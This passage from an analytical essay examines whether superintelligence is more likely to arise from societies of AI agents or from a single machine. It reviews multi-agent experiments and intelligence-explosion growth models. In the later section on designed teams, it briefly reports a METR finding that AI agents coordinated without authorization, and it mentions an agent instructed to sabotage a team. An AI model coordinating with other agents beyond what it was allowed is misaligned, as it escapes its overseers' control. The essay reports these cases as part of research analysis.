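In support of the first premise, Evans and colleagues say that primate intelligence increased with group size rather than habitat difficulty. Language then allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations without anyone having to rediscover it all, a process the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the "cultural ratchet". Writing, law and bureaucracy let people coordinate work over longer periods than any one participant could.

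The primate example does not fit the premise well. The cited research, by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, links larger groups to a larger neocortex (the outer part of the brain), so individual brains seem to have changed along with social life. Writing and bureaucracy are better examples because they greatly increased what societies could do while brains stayed much the same.

The second premise relies largely on a study by Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others. They examined reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The steps often resembled a debate in which participants with different views question and correct one another. The researchers report that encouraging this pattern improved the models' accuracy. The pattern also became more common when developers rewarded models only for correct answers, although nobody had trained them to debate.

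If the finding holds up, something like debate is useful for reasoning. But the debate takes place inside one model, so the finding fits a single superhuman machine as well as a society of them. A developer could conclude that one large model can reproduce the benefits of a group internally, much as Vinge expected a superhuman mind to be a society of simpler agents.

The third premise is about where language models got their abilities, but further gains don't have to come from the same source. A mathematician, for example, learns from teachers and books but may then make discoveries alone.

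The argument is weakest where it moves from the past to the future. Throughout recorded history, people could change their institutions much faster than their brains, so we would expect the fastest gains to have been social. AI removes that restriction. *From AGI to ASI* notes that human genetic evolution is slow, so most recent progress came from cultural change, but that AI systems could have rapid and detailed access to their own design. The historical pattern may therefore reflect the limits on what people could change more than the nature of intelligence in general.

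Evans and colleagues give good reasons to take collective superintelligence seriously. People already work with several AI agents at once, and an agent that faces a hard problem can start copies of itself, give each a part of the problem and combine the results. Evans and colleagues imagine each copy doing the same, so that a temporary society of agents grows and shrinks with the difficulty of the task. This makes a collective superintelligence easier to imagine, but it does not justify their confidence that the picture of a single superintelligent machine is "almost certainly wrong".

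They also write that the intelligence explosion is "already here" in one sense, citing debates inside models and collaboration between people and agents. These may be examples of collective intelligence, but an explosion in the narrower sense would also require each gain to speed up the next, and they offer no evidence of that.

### Can copies form a society?

Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. Each person has a different life history, but many of the agents may be copies of a few models, with the same training and blind spots.

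Suppose each member of a group answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and the group decides by majority vote. If the members' errors are independent, a group of three is right about 78% of the time, and a group of 101 is almost always right. If all 101 members are copies that make the same errors, the group is right 70% of the time, no better than one copy alone.

Voting is a bad use of AI copies, but they have better uses. *From AGI to ASI* attributes the intelligence of human organizations mainly to working in parallel and combining different specialties. Working in parallel doesn't require diversity, since a thousand identical programmers can each rewrite a different part of a large program. Copies can also share what they have learned directly and at high speed. An AI chief executive might be able to "talk" to every employee, so the organization would need fewer layers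 of management than a human one.

It is less clear whether copies can gain from differences between them. The paper describes it as an open research question whether near-identical language models that differ only in their instructions can achieve more together than separately. Developers could produce deeper differences by training a specialist on many lifetimes' worth of simulated experience and then copying it as needed. Evans and his coauthors propose giving agents distinct roles, such as devil's advocate, but a model told to look for errors may still miss those it was trained to overlook. The next section discusses experiments that test how much such arrangements help groups of AI agents.

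The objection is a particular problem for Evans and his coauthors because they argue that intelligence depends on distinct perspectives. If it does, the number of agents matters less than how many different kinds there are.

### Three kinds of recursive improvement

A society of AI agents could be large and varied without becoming more intelligent over time. *From AGI to ASI* distinguishes three ways AI could help produce better AI, each with a parallel in human evolution.

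| Kind | What improves | Human parallel | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Designs, such as program code, training methods and chips | Biological evolution | An AI system writes better code for training its successor |
| Memetic | The stock of reusable results, such as proofs, tools, notes and training data | Textbooks and the growth of culture | A model works longer on hard problems, and its successor learns from the results |
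| Cooperative | The division of labor in a group | Specialized occupations | Specialized agents do the same work with fewer resources, and the savings support more agents |

The game-playing program AlphaZero illustrates the memetic kind. Its design stayed fixed, but it learned from games against itself and used what it learned to play better ones, until it was superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. The growth of knowledge in Heylighen's global brain would also be largely memetic.

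One example given of the cooperative kind is Albert Einstein, who could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food. A library of all the physics of his day would not have solved that problem, because he depended on other people to produce enough food for those who did not farm.

All three kinds could occur in a single laboratory or across a worldwide network. Only the cooperative kind requires a group, and it comes closest to being a driver specific to collective intelligence.

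### Enlarging a group and reinvesting its gains

*From AGI to ASI* distinguishes cooperative improvement from enlarging a group with fixed resources. As a group grows, it uses more resources for communication, and eventually this outweighs the benefit of adding members. In cooperative improvement, specialization saves resources, and the group uses them to grow further or develop new specialties, which save more resources.

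Suppose each member of a group can do one unit of useful work, and coordinating each pair of members takes a thousandth of a unit. A group of 1,000 has about 500,000 pairs, so coordination uses about 500 units and leaves about 500. A group of 2,000 has about two million pairs, so coordination uses almost all of its 2,000 units. In this example, adding members beyond about 1,000 reduces the group's total output.

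Now suppose the group of 1,000 uses some of its output to find better ways of working together and halves the effort needed to coordinate each pair. It can then grow to 2,000 members and have about 1,000 units left after coordination, twice as much as before. Real organizations avoid much of this effort because not everyone has to talk to everyone else, but they also have to find better ways of organizing as they grow.

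One such round is an improvement, not an explosion. What happens next depends on how long the group takes to halve the cost again:

- If each halving takes longer than the last, growth slows down.
- If each takes the same time, output doubles at a steady pace, which is exponential growth.
- If the larger output lets the group find each halving sooner, every gain speeds up the next, and the group is in an intelligence explosion for as long as this continues.

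The same reasoning applies if the group invests in better members or tools. A collective explosion therefore requires a group to turn its gains into further improvements faster than those improvements become harder to find. The group's size and its lead over its best member are not enough to show whether it can do this.

Human societies have reinvested their gains for thousands of years. Farmers who produced a surplus could feed toolmakers, whose tools then made farming more productive. Hanson argued from such growth that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers answered that they would take too long. A gain of three IQ points per decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which would exceed the human level but fall far short of the gap between a mouse and a person. Human communities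 may have gained that much, but over about 100,000 years. Reinvestment by groups can therefore raise intelligence enormously, but too slowly for what most writers mean by a singularity.

AI could shorten the cycle. Training more human researchers takes years, but *From AGI to ASI* estimates that a company could run about 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new computers. Enlarging the group this way becomes reinvestment only if the additional researchers make the next ones cheaper, more capable or better organized. If they do so by designing better AI, the group would be improving its members through the process Good described.

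It is uncertain whether groups of AI agents can also drive progress by cooperating better. According to the report, improved cooperation could play either a major or a minor role. In today's groups, specialized agents are often just copies of the same general model with different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel.

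## Tests of whether AI agents in groups exceed their members

A thousand AI agents working together may achieve no more than the best of them would alone. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a checkable definition of collective intelligence, under which a group has it if the group's result on a task is better than the best result any member achieves alone. In symbols, g > max fᵢ, where g is the group's result and fᵢ is agent i's result alone. Li and colleagues exclude groups that were given a hierarchy or protocol in advance, because they want to know whether collective intelligence arises unplanned. But an intelligence explosion could just as well start in a designed team, so tests of designed teams matter too.

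"Best member" can mean the best on each question or the best overall. Suppose one agent answers every chemistry question correctly and every law question wrongly, and another does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each agent scores 50%. If they pass every question to whichever of them knows the subject, they score 100%, but they don't beat the better agent on any single question. Companies get much of their advantage this way, so a group can be very useful without passing the stricter test of beating its best member on each question.

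An experiment might find that agents coordinate by adjusting to what the others do, or that the group outperforms its best member. Neither result would show that the group can use its gains to make further gains, which a collective explosion requires.

### Group effects and repeated tries

A group makes more attempts than one agent, so it can score higher even if its members learn nothing from one another. Suppose an agent solves 60% of equally hard problems on one try, and separate tries are independent. Five such agents discuss each problem and solve 72%, but because they read one another's messages over several rounds, the discussion uses as much computation as 15 separate tries.

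| Method | Cost, in single tries | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One try | 1 | 60% |
| Majority vote over 5 tries | 5 | 68% |
| Discussion among 5 agents (assumed) | 15 | 72% |
| Majority vote over 15 tries | 15 | 79% |

The discussion does better than one agent or a vote among five, but worse than asking the same agent 15 times, which takes the same amount of computation. Repetition is even harder to beat if a computer can recognize a correct answer, for example by running a program on test cases. Then only one of five tries has to succeed, and the chance that at least one does is 99%.

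Copies of a model share some of their mistakes, so repetition helps less in practice than it would if their mistakes were independent, and researchers have to measure its benefit. Self-consistency, which means voting over repeated tries, is the natural standard for judging a group of copies of one model.

### Two million agents on a social network

Evans and colleagues see an early glimpse of the society they expect in Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and comment. Li and colleagues tested whether its more than two million agents were collectively intelligent. They disguised their own agents as ordinary members, had them post tasks and did not steer the replies. The tasks had three levels of difficulty:

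- **Reasoning together.** The agents posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, and 98.4% of the posts drew no comments. The discussions reached the right answer to 0.14% of the questions. Two of the models that commonly power Moltbook agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 7.0% and 15.7% correctly on their own.
- **Combining information.** The agents posted 103 grade-school math problems and scattered the necessary facts over comments from different accounts. Other members ignored 93 of the problems. They made 12 attempts at the rest, and 11 were correct.
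- **Taking turns.** In 50 threads, members only had to read the last number and post the next one. They ignored 35 threads, and just 6 of their 17 replies to the others continued the count correctly.

Moltbook clearly failed the test, but mainly because its members did not take part. They had little reason to answer, whereas Li and colleagues put the questions directly to the two comparison models. Only 35 of the hard questions drew any comments. The discussions got three of these right, and the two models alone got five and seven. These are too few correct answers to judge the quality of the discussions with much confidence. The math problems suggest that agents can use information from others when they try to, although a single agent with all the facts could have solved them too.

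The result is strong evidence against the idea that collective intelligence appears once there are enough agents. It is much weaker evidence about agents that share a goal, just as an exam question posted on a crowded notice board would be a poor test of what people can do together.

Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies*, argue that the shape of Moltbook's network limits its agents' collective intelligence. They treat a discussion among three or more agents as a "higher-order" interaction, since it may have effects that a series of two-way exchanges would not. They score how equally active the participants in a discussion are across the platform. The score is 1 if all are equally active and falls toward 0 as a few very active accounts dominate. Moltbook scored 0.41, compared with 0.52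 for discussions on Reddit and 0.69 for people meeting face to face at a conference.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of AI, because Moltbook also selects and displays posts differently from the human networks. Its population is also not purely autonomous. Lu and colleagues found signs of coordinated bot activity in 66% of the accounts, and 35% of the agents with profiles had verified X accounts that pointed to human operators.

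Lu and colleagues tested whether the form of interaction matters by running 1,040 simulations in which a habit could spread among 100 agents that followed fixed rules. When 5% of the agents started with the habit, it reached about 91% of them if they met in pairs but less than 2% if they met in groups of three or five. When 15% started with it, it reached 97% in groups of three, so groups had a tipping point below which the habit spread far less than in pairs.

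Much of this follows from the simulations' rules. In pairs, an agent had a 5% chance of picking up the habit from one other agent. In groups of three, both of the others had to have the habit, and if 5% of agents have it, there is only a 1 in 400 chance that two randomly chosen agents both do. The simulations show that a rule requiring agreement can block a habit that would otherwise spread, but not that larger groups think better.

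Lu and colleagues also had 22 language models discuss whether to state their confidence and number their points in technical conversations. The equality scores hardly varied between models, as expected when the experimenters decide who talks to whom. But adoption of the habit ranged from almost none to almost complete under the same conditions, depending on the model, which fits poorly with their conclusion that connections matter more than the agents themselves. They acknowledge that they measured the spread of a convention, and that it remains untested whether groups solve problems better than their most capable member.

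Agents can organize without a plan. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had coordinated without authorization the month before. Such a case is evidence that agents can coordinate, but it does not show that a group outperforms its best member.

### Where designed teams gain and lose

Most teams of AI agents have a shared task and a structure that someone designed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of team:

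- The members work separately, and a program joins their results together without comparing them.
- A coordinator divides the work and combines the results.
- The members debate with one another until they agree.
- A coordinator directs members who can also talk to one another.

They tested these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations. The table gives a single agent's average success rate and the relative change in that rate with the best and worst kinds of team.

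| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and team designs, using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3%. Teams did well in financial analysis because the work divides easily. One agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could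 already see the inventory, and then used up its budget on messages.

The financial result is the clearest gain, but communication accounts for only part of it. The team whose members worked separately and never exchanged a message gained 57%, while the other three team designs gained between 73% and 81%. About 70% of the best team's advantage was therefore available without communication, from members covering more material.

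It is also unclear how much the teams' advantage depended on using more tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as equal, but they also report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as single agents. They did not compare teams with a vote over repeated tries by one agent. Their results show that some teams outperform one agent on tasks that are easy to divide, but not that they would outperform the same agent if it could use as many tokens on repeated tries.

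Teams tended to help less when one agent was already good at the task. Kim and colleagues estimated that adding agents usually made results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This fits the table only loosely, since teams gained slightly on office tasks, where one agent succeeded 63% of the time. The evidence for the pattern was also only suggestive after Kim and colleagues accounted for having data from just six kinds of task. But the pattern agrees with evidence cited in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) that more capable models benefit less from working with others.

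If this holds, the advantage of teams on any given task will shrink as models improve, which would be a problem for a theory in which teams drive progress. Its defenders can reply that better models will take on harder tasks, at which a single agent still usually fails. Teams might then always be useful, though the tasks they help with would keep changing.

### Why teams hold back their best member

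The teams in that study mostly consisted of copies of one model, so they had little expertise to share. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) combined different models, some much stronger than others. Four agents gave their own answers, discussed the question for four rounds and then voted. On five tests of knowledge and reasoning, the teams scored 6% to 41% below their best member.

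Pappu and colleagues may have set a demanding standard, since they defined the expert on these tests as whichever model did best on each problem. But they also gave teams a ranking task from research on human groups, and gave one agent in each team all the relevant expert knowledge. The teams still did worse than that agent alone, even when they were told which agent was the expert. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

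The agents therefore had more trouble deferring to the expert than identifying it. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams diluted the expert's influence further. The same habit protected them from sabotage, because one agent instructed to do harm had little effect on the outcome. Pappu and colleagues suggest that training models to be agreeable may be partly responsible. If so, developers might be able to train the habit away, but they would then need another defense against a harmful member.

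A designer could also skip the discussion and send each question to the agent best suited to it. This would remove the loss and keep the benefit of having several specialists, as in the example of chemistry and law. But every answer the team gave would still be one that a single member could have produced.

### Debate at equal cost

Several studies directly compare groups of agents with repeated tries by a single agent. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) gave debate and self-consistency the same number of tokens. Debate scored 2.3 to 5.6 percentage points lower in four comparisons, although the margin of error excluded zero in only one of them. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might debate better.

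A single agent may also do better by thinking for longer. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one agent told to work carefully and check its answer got 66.7% of a set of hard multiple-choice questions right, using 619 tokens. A debate among copies of the same model got 60.7% right and used 17,401 tokens, about 28 times as many. The different instructions may explain part of the gap.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested questions that require several facts and found that the result depended on the token budget for thinking. With 100 tokens, a team of agents working in sequence scored 46% and a single agent 33%. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55% to 51%. But the budget covered only the thinking that the experimenters requested, and at the smallest setting the team wrote nearly four times as many visible words as the single agent.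 The team's lead there may have come from thinking outside the budget.

Other comparisons favor groups. *PACE* (2026) reports that, at similar cost, debate beat self-consistency by 1.3 percentage points and mixture-of-agents, in which models combine one another's answers, beat it by 2.7. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports a larger gain for its multi-agent method, which reached 84.6% accuracy with 1.54 million tokens, while self-consistency stayed below 78% at every budget tested. This result needs independent confirmation, since the method's developers chose the comparison and had an interest in the outcome. But if voting really levels off while a team continues to improve, the team is doing more than making extra attempts.

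These results do not support a general rule that groups do better or worse than single agents. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) likewise calls the evidence mixed and dependent on the task. One advantage it lists is that a team can divide up material too long for any single agent to take in. Asking one agent again would not help much in such cases, because it would miss part of the material each time. This advantage does not apply to debates over short questions.

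### Debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) to argue that reasoning is social. In that study, an AI judge looked for signs of conversation in models' written reasoning on 8,262 problems. It found far more in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model than in that of similar models without special training in reasoning, even when the texts were about equally long.

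This comparison alone cannot show that the conversations made the models more accurate, since training might have improved both. Kim and colleagues therefore experimented on a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity associated with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and changed the pattern's strength while the model worked on arithmetic puzzles like making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

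Strengthening the pattern linked to surprise does affect accuracy, but it may not do so by creating a society. It also made the model check its results and abandon failed attempts more often, which a single careful thinker would also do. When Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen patterns, those related to conversation improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than the others. This suggests that most of the large gain came from something specific to surprise, not from conversation in general.

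In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained two small models to imitate either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, and then rewarded them for correct answers. After 40 steps of training with rewards, one model had reached 38% accuracy with dialogues and 28% with monologues. After 150 steps, the other had reached 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues. Dialogue therefore seems to help models learn to reason, at least for small models and simple puzzles.

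Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the accuracy of reasoning models on hard problems, but their interventions involved smaller models and mostly arithmetic puzzles, and the evidence for large models on hard problems is statistical. The experiments also cannot show whether a group outperforms its best member, because the voices in the text are parts of one model's output and cannot be run separately to test how well each does alone.

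### From a better group to a self-improving one

Experiments so far have concentrated on very small teams or a very large, loosely connected crowd. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested up to nine agents and found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of members. Extending their trend to ten agents gives about 157 turns per task, compared with 7 for one agent. Moltbook has millions of members but no common task. An automated company with thousands of agents, a clear goal and a division of labor would fall between the two, and neither provides much evidence of how it would perform. The tasks tested were also short compared with designing a chip or running a research program, where dividing the work should matter most.

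None of these experiments measured whether a group's gains led to further gains. To test this, researchers could give a team of agents a fixed amount of computing power and let it use whatever it saved to improve its tools, notes and division of labor. An explosion would require the team's use of computing power on a standard set of tasks to fall faster with each round.

The test would need to compare the group with a single agent that used the same computing power to improve its own tools and notes. If the single agent improved just as quickly, the feedback would be real but would not depend on the group. Researchers would also have to keep the underlying model fixed, since a team that received a better model every few months might appear to be improving itself when most of the improvement came from the model's developers.

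The dialogue experiment by Kim, Lai and colleagues comes closest to one round of this process. A model with 32 billion parameters wrote dialogues that resembled a group's discussion, and training on them made a model with 3 billion parameters a faster learner. But the student was much smaller than the teacher, and the experiment ended before the student wrote any dialogues of its own. A second round would have to show that the student's dialogues were better training material than the ones it had learned from.

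## Whether the growth equations tell the scenarios apart

Nobody has yet measured whether the gains of an AI system or a group of agents lead to further gains at an increasing rate. Economists and computer scientists have, however, written equations for what would happen if they did. The simplest is

dI/dt = c·I^(1+e)

Here I is the level of intelligence, dI/dt is the speed at which it rises, and the constant c sets the initial pace. Dividing both sides by I gives the growth rate, c·I^e, so the exponent e determines how the growth rate changes as intelligence rises. If e is zero, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. If e is positive, the rate rises and growth is hyperbolic. If e is negative, the rate falls.

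Suppose intelligence starts at 1 and c is 0.5 a year. When e is not zero, the solution is I = (1 − e·c·t)^(−1/e), which gives the following levels:

| | e = 0.2 | e = 0 | e = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| Year 5 | 32 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Year 9 | 100,000 | 90 | 25 |
| Year 10 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

With e = 0.2, the solution is 1/(1 − 0.1t)⁵. The denominator reaches zero at year 10, so the curve has a mathematical singularity there. Each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. With e = 0, every doubling takes 1.4 years, and with e = −0.2, each takes 15% longer than the last. Only a positive e produces an intelligence explosion in the narrow sense, in which each gain speeds up the next.

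After one year, the highest and lowest curves differ by only 5%. No measure of intelligence is that precise, so an observer could not tell early on which curve the world was following.

### A population formula with a date

The best-known early model of this kind was about people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted the same type of equation to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. As Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the best fit had an exponent e of about 1. The solution was

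N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The denominator reaches zero on Friday, November 13, 2026.

Von Foerster and his colleagues attributed the growth to cooperation. In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, so growth slows. But the researchers argued that because people can communicate, a larger human population might be better at overcoming the dangers and shortages of its environment. Their model describes feedback in a collective and does not require any individual to become more intelligent.

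The formula did well for about three decades. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the population was about 5.3 billion, and Willms notes that the population was still above the formula's figure in 1994. But growth had already fallen below the rate the formula implies, which is roughly one divided by the number of years left until the singularity, or 2.1% in 1980 and more each year after that. Actual growth averaged 1.8% a year in the 1980s, down from 2.0% in the 1960s. For November 2025, a year before the singularity, the formula gives 179 billion people, more than twenty times the actual number.

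### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer, who presumes that the doomsday date was a joke, supplied the economic theory that the formula lacked. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived hyperbolic growth from two assumptions. One is that technology limits how many people the land can support, and the other is that more people have more ideas. The derivation runs as follows:

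1. Let p be the population and A the level of technology. On a fixed amount of land, total output is A·p^α, where α is less than 1 because each additional worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is therefore A/p^(1−α).
2. Population grows when income is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so income stays near that level. This makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, p is proportional to A³, and technology that is 10% better supports 33% more people.
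3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology is therefore g·p, where g is the inventiveness of one person.
4. Since p is proportional to A³, population grows three times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Its growth rate is 3g·p, so dp/dt = 3g·p².

This is the first equation with e = 1, the exponent that von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting a curve. Kremer's data go back a million years, to a population of about 125,000 that grew by 0.0003% a year. Between about AD 1 and 1800, the population grew from 170 million to 900 million, and its growth rate rose from about 0.06% to 0.6% a year. The early figures are guesses, but they would have to be very inaccurate for such a large acceleration to be an error.

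Kremer also explained why growth stopped following the curve. Families cannot grow without limit, so once technology improves fast enough, population falls behind it and income rises. At low incomes, people who become richer have more surviving children, but at high incomes they have fewer. Technology then keeps improving, but the number of inventors no longer rises in proportion. On this account, the acceleration ended for that reason rather than because people ran out of food or ideas.

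AI could restore the link between higher income and more researchers. People tend to have fewer children as they get richer, but a company that earns more from better technology can spend the money on running more AI researchers.

### Solomonoff's research community

*From AGI to ASI* identifies Ray Solomonoff as the first to discuss hyperbolic growth in connection with self-improving AI. Chalmers credits him with the speed explosion, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. This is a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) began with a machine about as capable as a human scientist and asked what would happen as people bought more such machines.

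Let S be the size of the computer science community, including machines, with S = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let m be the amount spent on artificial researchers each year. Solomonoff assumed that:

- the community grows as fast as the money buys computing power, so dS/dt = m·x
- the growth rate of x is proportional to the size of the community, at 0.173·S a year, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years when S = 1.

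Together these give dS/dt = 0.087·(S² − 1) + m. Once the community is large, the S² term dominates, so the exponent e is again 1.

If a year's spending at the initial price buys machines equal to the whole human community (m = 1), the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51 years. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the singularity take less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold, not infinitely.

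The equations describe a research community that grows by adding artificial members, none of which needs to be more intelligent than a person. One of the founding models of self-improving AI is therefore also a model of a growing group.

In an afterthought, Solomonoff questioned whether a group was the right comparison. He thought that two scientists working more or less independently achieve about twice as much as one, but that a machine with twice the capacity would achieve much more, because all its parts could communicate quickly and in full detail. If so, one large machine would improve faster than a community with the same total capacity. He gave no evidence for this. The experiments in which teams of AI agents held back their best member support it only weakly, since those agents communicated in words.

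### One research equation

Most recent models build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s. Leaving out constants, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−b)·R^k

where A is the level of technology and R is the research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent b measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, which is Thorstad's objection in mathematical form. The exponent k measures how much additional researchers contribute. If k is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if k is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.

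The growth rate of technology is R^k/A^b, where R is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. If R is fixed, growth slows as technology advances. Growth stays constant only if R also grows, with k times its growth rate equal to b times the growth rate of A. Each doubling of researchers then brings k/b doublings of technology. This could explain how Moore's law held steady for decades while the number of researchers rose about 18-fold.

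A runaway requires R to rise because A does. Suppose R is proportional to A^m, so that m measures how strongly better technology increases research. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − b + mk)

This is the first equation again, with e = mk − b. Growth runs away if mk is greater than b. We can now compare the recursive and collective scenarios by asking what makes R rise.

**AI replaces researchers.** Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A and m is 1. The condition for a runaway is k > b.

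**Tools improve a fixed number of people.** Suppose that doubling the quality of their tools makes researchers only 41% more productive, so m is 0.5. The condition is then k > 2b, which is harder to meet. It also applies only while the tools can take over more work. Once people are near the 1/h limit set by the share of the work they must still do themselves, R stops rising, m falls to zero, and technology's growth rate declines as it would with a fixed number of researchers.

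**A growing group has to coordinate its members.** Suppose each of n members contributes one unit of work, and coordinating each pair takes d units. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the useful work left is n − d·n²/2. This is greatest when n = 1/d, where it equals 1/(2d). To gain from adding members beyond that size, the group has to lower d. If A now stands for how well the group can organize itself, and d is proportional to 1/A, then the best size and the useful work at that size are both proportional to A, so m = 1 and the condition is again k > b.

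A group that gets better at cooperating can therefore follow the same equation as AI software that improves itself. To do so, it needs a supply of new members and coordination costs that keep falling. The supply of people is limited, and the supply of AI agents depends on computers. If coordination costs fall more slowly than 1/A, m is below 1.

The following example uses k = 0.6, b = 0.4 and c = 0.5 throughout, so that only the source of additional research differs. The values of m are invented.

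| Source of additional research | m | e | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces researchers | 1 | 0.2 | Infinite after 10 years |
| Tools improve a fixed number of people | 0.5 | −0.1 | About 58 at year 10, with slowing growth |
| A growing group lowers coordination costs | 0.8 | 0.08 | Infinite after 25 years |

A different choice of m would change the order. In Kremer's model, population rises with the cube of technology, so m is 3 and the condition for a runaway is easy to meet. He estimated k at 1.2 and b at 0.6, which would mean that larger populations are more inventive per person, perhaps because they allow more specialization and more contact between inventors. These estimates rest on rough figures for modern growth, but they are a reason not to assume that collectives always have weaker feedback.

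### The same exponent at different speeds

Although the feedback in Kremer's model was strong, it took hundreds of thousands of years to become noticeable because growth started extremely slowly, when there were few people and each was unlikely to invent anything. The exponents describe how the growth rate changes with the level of technology, but they do not set that initial pace. Delays also matter, and the research equation leaves them out.

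*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor to show how much delays can matter. In the reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay and the reaction could not grow without them. If prompt neutrons alone had reached the same factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The example shows that two processes with the same feedback per round can differ in speed by a factor of more than a thousand, though Yudkowsky does not claim that intelligence behaves like uranium.

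The scenarios have very different delays. A child takes decades to become a scientist, a new AI model takes months to develop, and a team may reorganize in a week. These delays distinguish human genetics from the other scenarios much more clearly than they distinguish machines from networks.

### Forethought's three explosions

Delays are central to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research organization Forethought. The paper distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI might write better AI software, design better chips, or, with the help of robots, build more chip factories. A software explosion needs only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion adds chip design, and a full-stack explosion needs all three.

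| Explosion | Main delay in the added loop | Room for growth from the added loop | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 13 factors of ten | About 50% |
| AI-technology | Many months to put new chip designs into production | A further 6 or so | About 75% |
| Full-stack | Years to build new factories | A further 5 or so, plus 9 with solar power from space | About 90% |

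The growth is in effective computing power, which combines the number and quality of chips with the efficiency of software. The last column gives the chance that progress keeps accelerating once AI has taken over the work, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

For software, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate that each doubling of cognitive input produces 1.2 doublings of output. This number is k/b in the research equation, and the central estimate implies a runaway because it is above 1. But the plausible range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both progress that quickly fizzles out and explosive growth. Their 50% figure fairly reflects that range, but it is not a measurement.

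The evidence is stronger for hardware. Historically, each doubling of all the inputs to chip research has produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Some of those inputs were equipment, so AI that supplied only the thinking would achieve less. For factories, if robots can build robots and everything else a factory needs, doubling the number of robots doubles how many more they can build, and any improvement in the robots pushes the return above 1.

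The loops most likely to accelerate are therefore also the slowest, and they involve more of the economy. A software explosion could happen in one company's data centers, but a full-stack explosion would need mines, power plants, machine tools and chip factories, much like the growing society in Kremer's model with robots in place of people. In their review of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek reach the related conclusion that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. On their account, very fast economic growth could come mainly from machines that copy themselves without getting any smarter.

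### Several loops at once

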